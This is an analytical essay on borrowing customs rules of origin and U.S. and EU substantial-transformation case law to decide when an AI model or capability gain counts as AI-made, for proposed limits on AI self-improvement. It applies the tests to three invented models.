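# Trade rules of origin as a template for attributing AI contributions to models

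## What rules of origin decide, and why AI models might need something like them

Rules of origin are the legal criteria customs authorities use to decide which country a product comes from. The decision matters because a bicycle may enter a market duty-free from one country but be subject to a tariff from another and a quota from a third. The origin is easy to identify if one country supplied the steel, cut the gears and assembled the bicycle, but few manufactured goods are made that way. If the steel is Brazilian, the gears are Japanese and the bicycle was assembled in Cambodia, no hidden fact settles where it is "really" from, so customs authorities need a rule for choosing a country.

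AI developers face a similar problem. They now build new models partly with the help of older ones, and some people want to limit how far that can go while leaving researchers free to use AI as a tool. Enforcing such a limit requires a way to decide when a model, or a gain in what models can do, counts as the work of AI. Customs officials have spent decades deciding the origin of products that have many makers, so customs law is a natural place to look for a method.

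### Two kinds of rules and two basic cases

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty behind the modern trading system, contained no origin rules, so each country set its own. A country could even keep several rules and choose among them by purpose (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2016, *International and Regional Trade Law*). By the late 1980s this was causing problems. Countries were signing more trade agreements, each with its own origin rules. Quotas on textiles and steel led to disputes about where goods came from. Governments also accused exporters of using factories in third countries to avoid anti-dumping duties (extra charges on goods sold abroad too cheaply). The negotiators who created the World Trade Organization (WTO) responded with the *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, which separates two kinds of rules.

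Non-preferential rules must assign every product a country of origin for ordinary trade policy, such as anti-dumping duties, quotas, "made in" labels, government purchasing and trade statistics. Preferential rules decide only whether goods qualify for the lower tariffs that countries grant under a trade agreement or unilaterally. A jacket can therefore carry a label naming the country where it was sewn and still not qualify for the duty-free rate for that country's goods, if the trade agreement also requires local fabric.

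An AI rule could draw on both kinds. Whether a model counts as AI-made is a yes-or-no question, like whether the jacket qualifies. But exporters want their goods to pass a preferential test, while an AI developer facing a limit would want its model to fail. This makes the AI rule more like anti-dumping, where origin can trigger a duty and producers reorganize their factories to avoid it. The jacket also shows that one product can correctly have different origins for different purposes. Similarly, a test good enough for a public label on a model might be much too loose, or too strict, to trigger a ban.

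Both kinds of rules distinguish two situations. In the first, one country produced the good entirely, as with a crop it grew or an ore it mined. Trade lawyers call such goods "wholly obtained". In the second, several countries contributed to the good, and the WTO agreement assigns origin to the country of the last substantial transformation, meaning the last place where processing turned the inputs into a new product. Members agreed to apply these two tests once they had harmonised their non-preferential rules, which they expected to do within three years.

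Three tests usually do the work of deciding whether a transformation was substantial enough:

- A *tariff-shift rule* grants origin when the foreign inputs and the finished product fall under different codes in the Harmonized System, the international numbered list of goods that customs authorities use.
- A *value-added percentage* grants origin when a stated share of the product's value comes from the country or trade area in question.
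- A *named-process rule* grants origin to the place where a listed operation happened, such as weaving the cloth.

Joseph LaNasa, in a 1996 paper that Weiler and colleagues excerpt, counts a fourth method, in which officials and courts judge case by case whether a new and different article has emerged. He observes that all four methods aim to stop simple assembly and packaging from conferring origin. In AI development, the counterpart of packaging could be a person pressing the button on a training run that agents designed, or an agent fixing some typos in the code. Neither contribution determines whether the model is a human product or an AI one.

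### How developers build a frontier model, and where AI enters

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Building one starts with pre-training. Engineers run an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, making small changes to the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training adjusts it further, using examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and practice on tasks whose results a program can check. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

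Both stages involve a lot of research. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a full run, teams test data mixtures, network designs and training recipes on small models, and most of those trials yield nothing useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). AI assistance, meaning any work by AI systems that goes into making another model, is now part of all this work, though more in some areas than others.

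AI contributions are clearest in code. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and overstate the productivity gain, and an origin test that counted lines would have the same problem.

AI agents have taken on more of the work of running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A more open-ended trial is more relevant to attribution. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether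 a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them design every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so whether the finding is credited to the agents or to people depends on whether attribution is based on the experiments or the choice of question.

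Agents also monitor training runs, which can crash or go wrong in subtler ways. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures that its agents succeeded at 79% of such checks and at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The claim that "AI did the research" can therefore be true of one part of a project but not another.

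Training data is a different sort of contribution, because it goes into the product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. That is routine help, and the code is like a machine in a factory. A model can also write the training text itself, which is more like the cloth in the jacket. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it passes on abilities even if no agent touches the new model's code or runs an experiment.

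People still make most research choices. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the percentages don't show how typical human and machine judgement compare, but the trend is informative. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) both describe people as still making the higher-level choices about research priorities and which results to pursue.

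If "wholly obtained" has an AI counterpart, it would be a model that no AI system helped to make or, at the other extreme, one that AI systems made with no people involved. Leading companies have almost stopped making the first kind, and nobody has yet built the second. The models that matter to a regulator are therefore all mixed cases, which are also the hard cases in trade law.

### Limits that need a line

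The far end of this development is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention. Amodei's essay places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from data-filtering code and other routine uses, and calls for "a principled way to draw a line" between the extremes. Its central proposal, quoted in full by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is a waiting period during which developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), who thinks the offer hopelessly small, reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is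 willing to pace the frontier* that the company will keep each frontier-advancing model away from capabilities research for the first 14 days after training.

A waiting period, which bars one named model from one kind of work for a fixed number of days, avoids only part of the attribution problem. Nobody has to work out what percentage of the next model is AI-made, but someone still has to decide what counts as using the barred model to enhance another. An engineer might ask the model to explain an error message. The model might write text for a customer that later turns up in a training set, or do safety research that happens to make training cheaper. The 14-day commitment depends on what the research is aimed at, while the proposed law, as Amodei words it, depends on what the model is used to enhance, so the two tests will give different results for the safety research.

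The rule's effect also depends on which improvements trigger the wait. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. That estimate generously assumes the wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model. If only a "significantly" better model triggers it, a company could release its progress in small steps, and the delay would shrink.

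The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has proposed far stricter rules in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VIII restricts research according to what it would advance. It covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed to build them, distributed training that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. Work on drug discovery, climate models and other specific applications stays legal so long as it does not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division sorts restricted work into "Controlled", which it monitors, and "Banned", and answers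 questions about the boundary. A differently worded *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and also covers improvements in frontier methods that would merely make AI development more efficient.

Neither text's restrictions depend on who or what did the research. A better training algorithm is forbidden whether it came from a thousand AI agents or one person working alone. This is a good way to draw a line, and it shows that a government can restrict AI progress without a theory of attribution. But it also stops human research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary in this case. People who want human-led work to continue with AI help need a distinction that Article VIII does not make.

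Attribution still comes up when the drafters discuss enforcement. In their notes on monitoring chips, they observe that inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model far more easily than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement now seems out of date, given Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for 2026.

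Other writers have identified the same gap. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

### The case for borrowing from trade law

The argument for using rules of origin as a template has three premises.

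1. A limit on AI self-improvement that still permits AI-assisted research needs a line between the two.
2. Where true origin is vague, trade law draws workable lines by means of proxies that the parties have agreed on and that officials can check.
3. Model development is similar enough to manufacturing for proxies of that kind to work.

The need for a line is the easiest point to accept, as long as the qualification about permitted research is kept. Without that qualification, a ban by subject matter, in the style of Article VIII, would be enough. Lifland favours another way to avoid needing a line, which is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Such a cap limits total computing power but leaves open how people and agents divide the work.

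The proxies used in trade law have some merit because customs officers can check them. An officer compares two tariff codes or checks a sum against invoices, and doesn't have to judge which country contributed most to a product. The WTO agreement requires governments to specify whichever test they use, including which tariff headings count, how to calculate the percentage, or exactly which operation confers origin. An exporter can ask for a ruling before trade begins and should have it within 150 days. The ruling then holds for three years if the facts stay comparable. A company about to spend a billion dollars on a model would value similar certainty.

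Rules of origin are workable, but they are not settled. The three-year programme to harmonise the non-preferential rules had a deadline of July 1998. Members missed it, set a new one for November 1999, and still had no finished set of rules when Weiler and colleagues published their volume in 2016. Trade continues because each importing country can apply its own rule at its border. An international limit on AI self-improvement would have less room for such differences, since a developer could move its work to whichever country counted AI contributions most leniently.

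Proxies are attractive because AI's contribution is hard to measure directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. As Lorica reports, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study is serious work on the right question, but it yields one rough figure for one company. A regulator could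 hardly repeat it for every model and then defend the answer in court.

The riskiest part of the analogy is the similarity between models and manufactured goods, though they do have some things in common. Developers build models in stages, from inputs that have prices, and the process leaves records such as compute bills, code histories, and logs of what each agent ran and for how long. One developer's output becomes another's raw material, as cloth does for jackets. AI governance also already relies on proxies. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), with a lower ceiling of 10²³ for post-training according to MIRI's *Summary*. It uses the number of operations as a proxy for danger because inspectors can check it, although nobody knows what amount of computation makes a model dangerous.

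Trade in goods also differs from AI development. Customs officers can stop goods at a border and demand papers, but a company can use a model it trained internally without any such check. Each step in making a bicycle happens in one country or another, while an engineer and an AI agent may work on the same function at the same time, each correcting the other. AI has no equivalent of the Harmonized System, an agreed list that helps show when one product has become another. Proxies for AI contributions would also become outdated faster than a rule about weaving cloth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed threshold would within three years admit models with capabilities that once needed 27 times as much computation.

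Tariffs and limits on AI self-improvement also serve different purposes. A tariff can work tolerably well with a somewhat arbitrary definition of origin, because much of what importers need is predictability. A limit on self-improvement is meant to prevent harm, and an easy measure of how much of the work AI did may have little to do with that harm.

The MIRI treaty cites a related area of law, the American "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export. However, no known published proposal applies rules of origin to AI research help. The applications of trade law to AI models that follow are therefore new and have no record of use.

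### Three invented models

The three fictional models below make the tests of origin easier to judge. Their round numbers are chosen so that the tests give different results. Costs are in millions of dollars, and Model B's capability scores come from a single imaginary benchmark.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Breakdown** | Training compute 600; experiment compute 200; staff 150; AI agents' inference 50 | Human-led base model 900; AI-led post-training 100, of which agents' inference 20 | Training text from an earlier model 3; everything else 7 |
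| **What AI did** | Agents wrote 90% of the code and logged three workdays for every human workday | Agents led post-training | An earlier model wrote 70% of the training text; a human team did the training |
| **Capability scores** | None given | Predecessor 40; base model 44; finished model 60 | None given |

Model A is close to how a leading company works in 2026. Agents account for three quarters of its workdays, and OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human one. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Model A's agents also wrote nearly all the code, yet running them took only 5% of the budget.

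In Model B, the human and AI contributions fall into separate stages, though in practice they are usually harder to separate. The stage that AI led cost a tenth of the money and produced 16 of the 20 points by which the finished model beats its predecessor. Some of those points might also have come if people had led the same stage.

A human team wrote the code, chose the experiments and ran the training for Model C without any AI agents, on a budget one hundredth the size of the other two. But most of its training data came from another model. Whether Model C counts as an AI product therefore depends on whether one looks at who did the work or where the data came from, just as a garment's origin can depend on whether a rule looks at where it was sewn or where its cloth was made.

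## Substantial transformation: when processing makes a new thing

Under American law, a product that contains foreign materials comes from the country where a manufacturer turned them into a new and different article, with a name, character or use distinct from that of the materials. Congress put that wording in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which limits what the federal government may buy from abroad, and the rules for "made in" labels are almost identical. Neither the Act nor its regulations explain how different an article has to be, so judges have worked that out case by case. The cases that companies lost are the most useful here, because they show how much work a company can put into a product without making it a new one.

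### Corks, shoe uppers and flashlights

The test grew out of a dispute over beer corks. An 1890 law refunded the import duty on foreign materials that a company manufactured into goods for export, and the brewer Anheuser-Busch claimed $27,000 for corks from Spain. Its workers sorted and branded the corks, blew out the dust, bugs and worms, washed and steamed them, and dipped them in glycerin and alcohol mixed to a secret recipe. The whole treatment took one to three days. Untreated corks would have let the gas escape and made the beer taste of cork.

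In *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the brewer, holding that manufacture must produce a new and different article and that cleaning and coating a cork for a special use does not. Justice McKenna wrote that manufacture implies a change, "but every change is not manufacture". The Court decided the case on the ground that the corks were still bottle corks after treatment, however much it had improved them.

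In the second case, Uniroyal used American leather to make shoe uppers in Indonesia that were complete shoes except for the outsole. Stride-Rite bought them in the United States, cemented and stitched on the soles, and sold the shoes as Sperry Top-Siders. Imports had to be marked with their country of origin unless an American manufacturer transformed them, and customs officers stopped 82 unmarked pairs. In *Uniroyal, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Maletz (1982) agreed with the officers. Twelve pairs of uppers took about four hours to make and half an hour to sole, and the labour for making them cost about eight times as much as the labour for soling them. But the deciding factor was that the upper was "the very essence of the completed shoe" and remained recognisable after soling. Maletz compared attaching the soles to sewing buttons on a dress shirt. He also noted that the upper's intended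 use never changed, since Uniroyal had made it to receive a sole.

Intended use mattered even more in the flashlight case. Energizer wanted to sell the military a flashlight with about fifty parts, nearly all of them Chinese, which its workers in Vermont assembled in about seven minutes. In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Barnett (2016) ruled that the flashlight was Chinese. The parts kept their names after assembly; a lens ring, for example, was still called a lens ring. Their character didn't change either, because assembly didn't alter any part's shape or material. Energizer argued that the use had changed because none of the parts could work as a flashlight on its own. Barnett instead asked whether each part already had a fixed end use when it arrived. Each one did, including the wires, which came already cut to length.

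Energizer also pointed out that American production made up 45% of the flashlight's $23.55 cost. Barnett gave this little weight because the money paid for seven minutes of simple work. He noted that courts disagree about whether added value should count. One court rejected added value as a test because two importers could do identical work, charge different prices and end up with different origins. Courts also give little weight to a new name by itself.

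Companies win some of these cases. Barnett describes one in which workers in Hong Kong cut, scalloped and sewed embroidered Chinese cloth into pillowcases, which made the pillowcases a product of Hong Kong. In another, galvanising turned strong, brittle steel into a softer sheet that resisted corrosion and could be shaped. The two kinds of steel could replace each other in perhaps one or two percent of uses, so the court ruled that the sheet was a new article. But when a company heat-treated parts for hand tools, the court found that the parts kept the same character, even though the treatment changed the metal's internal structure.

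### The European version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), known as the Union Customs Code, sets a similar test in Article 60. A product made in more than one country originates where it underwent its "last, substantial, economically-justified processing or working". A business equipped for the purpose must have done the work, and the work must either result in a new product or represent "an important stage of manufacture".

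The second alternative makes the European test broader than the American one, because a stage can be important without producing a new article. The European Commission lists minimal operations that never confer origin. Under the *Brother International* judgment (reproduced on BAILII), however, assembly can confer origin if it is the decisive stage at which the use of the parts becomes definite and the goods acquire their specific qualities. Energizer's assembly would probably have failed that test too, since its parts had a definite use before they reached Vermont.

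The EU test requires processing to be "economically-justified", a condition with no American counterpart. The test dates from 1968, but according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *EU Customs Origin Rules Tighten*, the EU added a rule in 2016 that processing is not economically justified if its aim is to avoid tariffs or other trade measures. An official can therefore reject genuine factory work because of the company's reason for locating the factory where it did.

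### Where US customs thinks software is made

Federal agencies that buy software also need to know its origin, and sellers can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection for a ruling. These rulings are the closest existing precedent for AI models because the product is intangible, people in several countries worked on it, and officials have to identify the step that made it.

Programmers write source code, which people can read but a computer cannot run directly. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the zeros and ones that a computer can run. Programmers call the whole process a build, which usually includes fixing errors that come up and packaging the result for installation.

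The clearest statement of the agency's reasoning is in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *U.S. Government Procurement; Country of Origin of Data Protection Software* (2016), also known as HQ H268858. The Malaysian company e-Lock wrote four security products in Malaysia and built them in the United States. Officials ruled that the software was American, because the build changed all three things in the test:

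- The name changed from source code to object code.
- The character changed from computer code to finished software.
- The use changed from a set of instructions to a program that a computer could execute.

The agency has repeated this reasoning ever since, even when people in another country wrote most of the code. Its *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) concerns identity software for which a team in India wrote 80% of the source code. American engineers designed the product, cleaned up the code and authorised its transfer to an American platform, which compiled it automatically. Officials found that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States. They reached the same result in *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning; Software Products* (2019), even though the product was based on the open-source Android operating system, which other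 people had originally written. A company had modified Android in the United States and Canada and then built its own version in Virginia.

The agency's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) gives the fullest breakdown of the work. The FLY Server moves company files into Microsoft's online services. Its maker, AvePoint, divided the development hours as follows.

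| Step | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and product plan | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| User interface | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Specifications and architecture | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Writing source code | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Software build | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Testing | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Preparing for release | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| **All steps** | **68%** | **32%** | **100%** |

The officials found that the American build was enough by itself to create a new article. They did not use total hours, which would have favored the United States, or source code, which would have favored China.

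By 2025 the agency treated the build alone as enough to determine origin, but it did not start with so simple a rule. *Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software* (2014), a commentary in the trade journal The Government Contractor, covers the agency's first two rulings on downloadable software. The 2012 ruling gave French origin to a database product designed and built in France, though programmers in China had written the source code. The commentary notes that officials did not explain why the build was critical. In 2013 they gave more reasons for finding another AvePoint product, DocAve, to be American. The American team had corrected source code during the build, done 90% of the research and worked 68% of the hours.

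This reasoning is weaker than its long record suggests. A compiler changes the form of a program, but the source code already determines what the program does. Source code written for one product also has a fixed end use, and a fixed end use counted heavily against Energizer. The officials did not address that difficulty in any of the four rulings from 2016 to 2025. The build's great practical advantage as a test is that it happens on a server with a known address.

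The agency has been more careful about software's effect on hardware. In *Network Transceivers and High Speed Cabling Devices* (2016), the company AddOn imported two kinds of network transceiver, a device that sends and receives signals. One was blank and did nothing until AddOn installed its software in the United States. Officials ruled that this made it a new article of American origin. The other already worked with generic software, which AddOn replaced with its own so the device would work on particular companies' networks. Officials ruled that this was only customisation and that its origin remained Asian. Origin depended on whether the programming gave the device its identity or adapted one it already had.

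### Which kinds of training make a new model

A training run resembles a software build. The developer starts pre-training with text, code and a network of random numbers, and ends with a model whose numbers, called weights, a computer can run but people can barely read. Pre-training produces a new article under any of these decisions, much as AddOn's software turned its blank devices into new articles.

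The difficulty is deciding whose work it was. In the Unifyia case, a person gave permission and a machine did the compiling, and officials only needed to know that the machine was in the United States. A data centre's address doesn't show whether people or AI systems made the model running in it. Machines do the calculations in every training run, so an AI rule would have to credit whoever designed or supervised the run. People and AI agents often share that work.

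Later stages of training may not produce a new article. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples teach a working assistant to follow a company's house style, the closest precedent is the transceiver that already worked, and the assistant keeps its old origin. A large enough round of fine-tuning could change the assistant much more, so calling a process fine-tuning doesn't determine whether it makes a new article.

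*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, is harder to classify. Suppose it turns a base model into an agent that can run a week-long software project. The galvanised steel case supports calling the agent a new article, since few customers could use the base model in its place. In another case Maletz discusses, an imported paint paste had the right ingredients but was useless until an American company removed its impurities, and a court treated that as manufacture. Other cases point the other way. Developers make base models in order to train them further, just as Uniroyal made uppers to receive soles. The corks were also unfit for their job before treatment, yet the brewer lost. The change from base model to agent seems large enough to count as a change of character, but another round of training that makes an existing agent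 somewhat better does not.

*Distillation* can look like transformation or copying, depending on which input one considers. If the input is text that an older model wrote, training a new model on it is clearly a transformation, because text and a model differ in name, character and use. If the input is the older model's ability, distillation looks more like copying. The transceiver ruling discusses a 1982 case, *Data General*, about programming blank memory chips. The court noted that copying a pattern from a master chip can be quick, while developing the master takes time and expertise. American engineers had designed the pattern, so the court could credit the United States without deciding between the designer and the copier, but distillation often separates those two roles.

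*Compression* reduces the computing resources a model needs to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, while trying to preserve its behaviour. It should not change the model's origin, for the same reason that a treated cork was still a cork. The better reading of the software rulings supports this, because the original model was already a finished program on a larger computer. Read literally, the rulings could lead to a different answer, since officials have treated becoming executable as a change of use and a phone may be able to run only the compressed model.

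The remaining question is whether a gain in capability is a change of character. Barnett quotes a dictionary that defines character as a thing's "mark, sign [or] distinctive quality", and says courts often look for a substantial alteration. Under that standard, a model that does the same tasks more accurately has improved without changing character, while one that can do a new kind of work may have changed. The distinction is reasonable for labelling goods, but it fits badly with a limit on AI self-improvement. Much of the concern there is about gradual gains, such as a research agent becoming a little better at improving its successor each month. A long series of these gains could accumulate without any one of them producing a new article.

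The other two parts of the American test help even less. Developers choose model names for marketing reasons, so a change of name proves almost nothing. A change of use is easier to measure, since a regulator could check how often customers substitute one model for the other, as the court did with steel. But customers also abandon an old model when a new one does the same job better, so low substitution alone would not show a new use.

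### The three models under the test

Agents wrote 90% of Model A's code, but under the software rulings this matters no more than the 80% of Unifyia's code that came from India. The transformation is the training run, so Model A is a human product if people designed and supervised that run and an AI product if agents did. The cost breakdown and the count of workdays don't show which. An inspector would have to reconstruct who made the important decisions during training, and would probably find that people and agents had made them together. Customs law usually avoids this problem by relying on which country worked last, but joint decisions have no last contributor.

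Model B does have a clear sequence, since AI-led post-training followed a human-led base model, but there are two defensible readings of who made it. If post-training was a substantial transformation, it was the last one, and Model B is AI-made. The human-led work, which used nine tenths of the budget, would not affect the result. European officials could easily reach this conclusion, because they would only have to find that post-training was an important stage of manufacture. An American judge might instead follow the Uniroyal case and find that Model B is human-made, because post-training was a cheap final step added to an expensive product that already contained the essence of the finished model.

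Now suppose the company adds a week of human-run fine-tuning at the end, for $10 million. A rule that credited only the last step would make Model B human-made again, even though that step added 1% to the cost and perhaps didn't change the model's score. Trade law limits this last-step problem by requiring the last step to be substantial. Energizer's seven minutes of assembly did not qualify, and the agency's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Trimble GNSS R12i Receiver* (2024) found that a satellite receiver was still American after final assembly in Thailand. A week spent adjusting the model's tone should not qualify either.

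The requirement makes the trick harder but still possible. The company could have its staff run a final stage that teaches the model a new skill and adds three points. If the regulator counts that stage, the human stage determines the model's origin, even though the agents' post-training added sixteen points. If the regulator requires a gain of at least ten points, the company can instead divide the agents' post-training into four stages worth four points each. None of them would then count as a transformation, and Model B would keep the human origin of its base model. The reverse of Model B is more worrying, because a last-step rule could classify a model as human-made when agents led the base model and people led only the post-training.

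Model C counts as human-made because a human team turned text into a model. The Uniroyal case supports this. The leather in those uppers was American, but cutting and sewing it in Indonesia gave the uppers a new origin, and Model C's training text is comparable to the leather. The result is clear but not very satisfying, because much of what Model C can do may have come from the earlier model, and a team could repeat the process with each new generation and get a human-made model every time.

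### Unpredictability and advance rulings

Companies have trouble predicting the result of a case-by-case test. Barnett acknowledges that courts have no fixed threshold for the number of parts or the minutes of assembly, and no settled list of secondary factors. The corks and the paint paste were both unfit for use until an American company treated them, yet the two companies got opposite results. European rules are uncertain too. According to PwC's *ECJ case regarding non-preferential rules of origin*, steel pipes made in China and then cold-worked in India might qualify as Indian under the general test even if they failed the specific rule for that product. An AI developer would face more doubt than these companies because it would have no decided cases about models to consult.

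Defenders of the test can reply that its vagueness makes it harder to game. Energizer tried to use a fixed rule from the North American Free Trade Agreement, which defines simple assembly as fitting together five or fewer parts. Its flashlight had about fifty parts, so it would have passed. Barnett refused to apply that rule and noted that nineteen of the parts were screws, washers or nuts. A judge who can look at the whole process is hard to mislead with a count of minor parts, and a regulator with similar freedom could disregard a token week of human fine-tuning.

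Companies can also reduce their uncertainty by requesting an advance ruling, as AvePoint and e-Lock did. But the ruling's reliability depends on the information behind it. In the DocAve case, U.S. Customs and Border Protection received no documents to support the company's division of hours and presumed that the figures were correct. A ruling may not hold up later either. According to Deloitte Legal's *Relocating manufacturing operations to circumvent EU policy measures does not confer origin*, favourable Belgian decisions failed to protect Harley-Davidson. Rulings also take time, with AvePoint waiting five and a half months for its FLY Server decision and AddOn almost nineteen. With delays like these, a frontier model could be out of date before its developer learned whether the model was allowed.

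The software rulings show that a flexible test becomes easier to game once its results are predictable. After more than a decade of consistent decisions, any company that wants American origin for its software knows to run the build in the United States. That certainty helps honest sellers, but it also lets others get the origin they want by moving only that step. If a regulator consistently ruled that human-supervised post-training makes a model human in origin, developers would soon have people supervise the post-training, and agents could still do everything before it.

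## Tariff-shift and named-process rules: deciding origin by classification

Companies can't easily predict the result of a case-by-case test, so most trade agreements set origin rules for each product in advance, mainly tariff-shift rules and named-process rules. An official applying either kind doesn't have to judge whether an article is "new and different", because the negotiators made that judgement when they wrote the rule. They could do so because nearly every country already uses the same list of goods.

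### How a tariff-shift rule reads the Harmonized System

The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System of product codes, which governments use chiefly to set tariffs and count trade. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading. Chapter 18 covers cocoa and cocoa products, heading 1806 covers chocolate, and subheading 1806.32 covers unfilled chocolate bars. In many chapters the headings run from raw to finished goods, so cocoa beans come first in chapter 18, at 1801, and chocolate comes last. A change of code is therefore a rough sign that somebody has processed the goods.

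More than 200 countries and economic unions use the list, according to Morley's (2013) *Compendium of Procedural Mechanisms Used in the Application of Rules of Origin*, a guide prepared for Vanuatu. Countries that have joined the convention behind the list must use its numbers and descriptions unchanged up to the sixth digit. Customs officers in Chile and Japan should therefore give the same chocolate bar the same six-digit code.

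Suppose a Japanese factory makes plain chocolate bars for sale in Canada. Both countries belong to the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) trade agreement, so the bars can get a lower tariff if they originate in the TPP area. The factory uses cocoa beans from Ghana, sugar from Brazil and milk powder from New Zealand. Suppose also that the rule for chocolate requires only a change to heading 1806 from any other heading.

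The official can ignore the milk powder, because New Zealand belongs to the agreement and its milk counts as originating. Under the interpretative notes in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, only non-originating materials have to change code. The beans fall under heading 1801, the sugar under 1701 and the finished bars under 1806. Both foreign materials have changed heading, so the bars originate in the area, and the official doesn't have to compare the value of the cocoa with the skill of the chocolate maker.

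The result depends heavily on which level of the code the rule uses, as this table shows for three possible foreign inputs.

| Foreign input to a plain chocolate bar (1806.32) | Change of chapter | Change of heading | Change of subheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar (1701) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cocoa beans (1801) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bulk chocolate (1806.20) | Fails | Fails | Passes |

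A change-of-chapter rule would disqualify the Japanese bars because cocoa beans and chocolate are in the same chapter, even though they are clearly different products. A change-of-subheading rule would let a factory claim local origin for bars made by melting foreign bulk chocolate and pouring it into moulds. Roasting foreign beans would not confer origin under any of the three rules, since heading 1801 covers both raw and roasted beans. Every foreign material must make the required shift, so even a little Belgian bulk chocolate would disqualify the bars under the heading rule, though agreements often tolerate small amounts of unshifted material.

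Negotiators can also block a particular shift. To protect the area's cocoa grinders, who turn beans into cocoa paste (heading 1803), they could require a change to heading 1806 "from any other heading, except from heading 1803". Chocolate that a factory makes from Ivory Coast paste would then not qualify, even though paste and chocolate have different headings. Under the TPP's notes, such an exception means that the excluded material must itself originate in the area. The factory can still import beans and grind them, or buy paste that a Malaysian company has ground from Ghanaian beans, provided the paste meets its own origin rule.

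### Rules that name a process

Classification sometimes misses a change that matters. Frozen lobster keeps the same code when it is smoked, so smoking cannot produce a tariff shift. The TPP negotiators therefore named the process in the rule: lobster qualifies without a change of code if the producer smoked it and it had not already been smoked. For Norway lobster, the producer can instead show that at least 40% of the value comes from the TPP area.

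The best-known process rule is the "yarn-forward" rule for clothing, which appears in many American trade agreements. A shirtmaker may use imported cotton fibre, but producers in the free-trade area must spin the yarn, make the fabric, and cut and sew the shirt. Imported yarn disqualifies the shirt, even though yarn and shirts belong to different tariff chapters. Negotiators often write this rule as a tariff shift with a long exception for yarn and fabric, so the two kinds of rule overlap.

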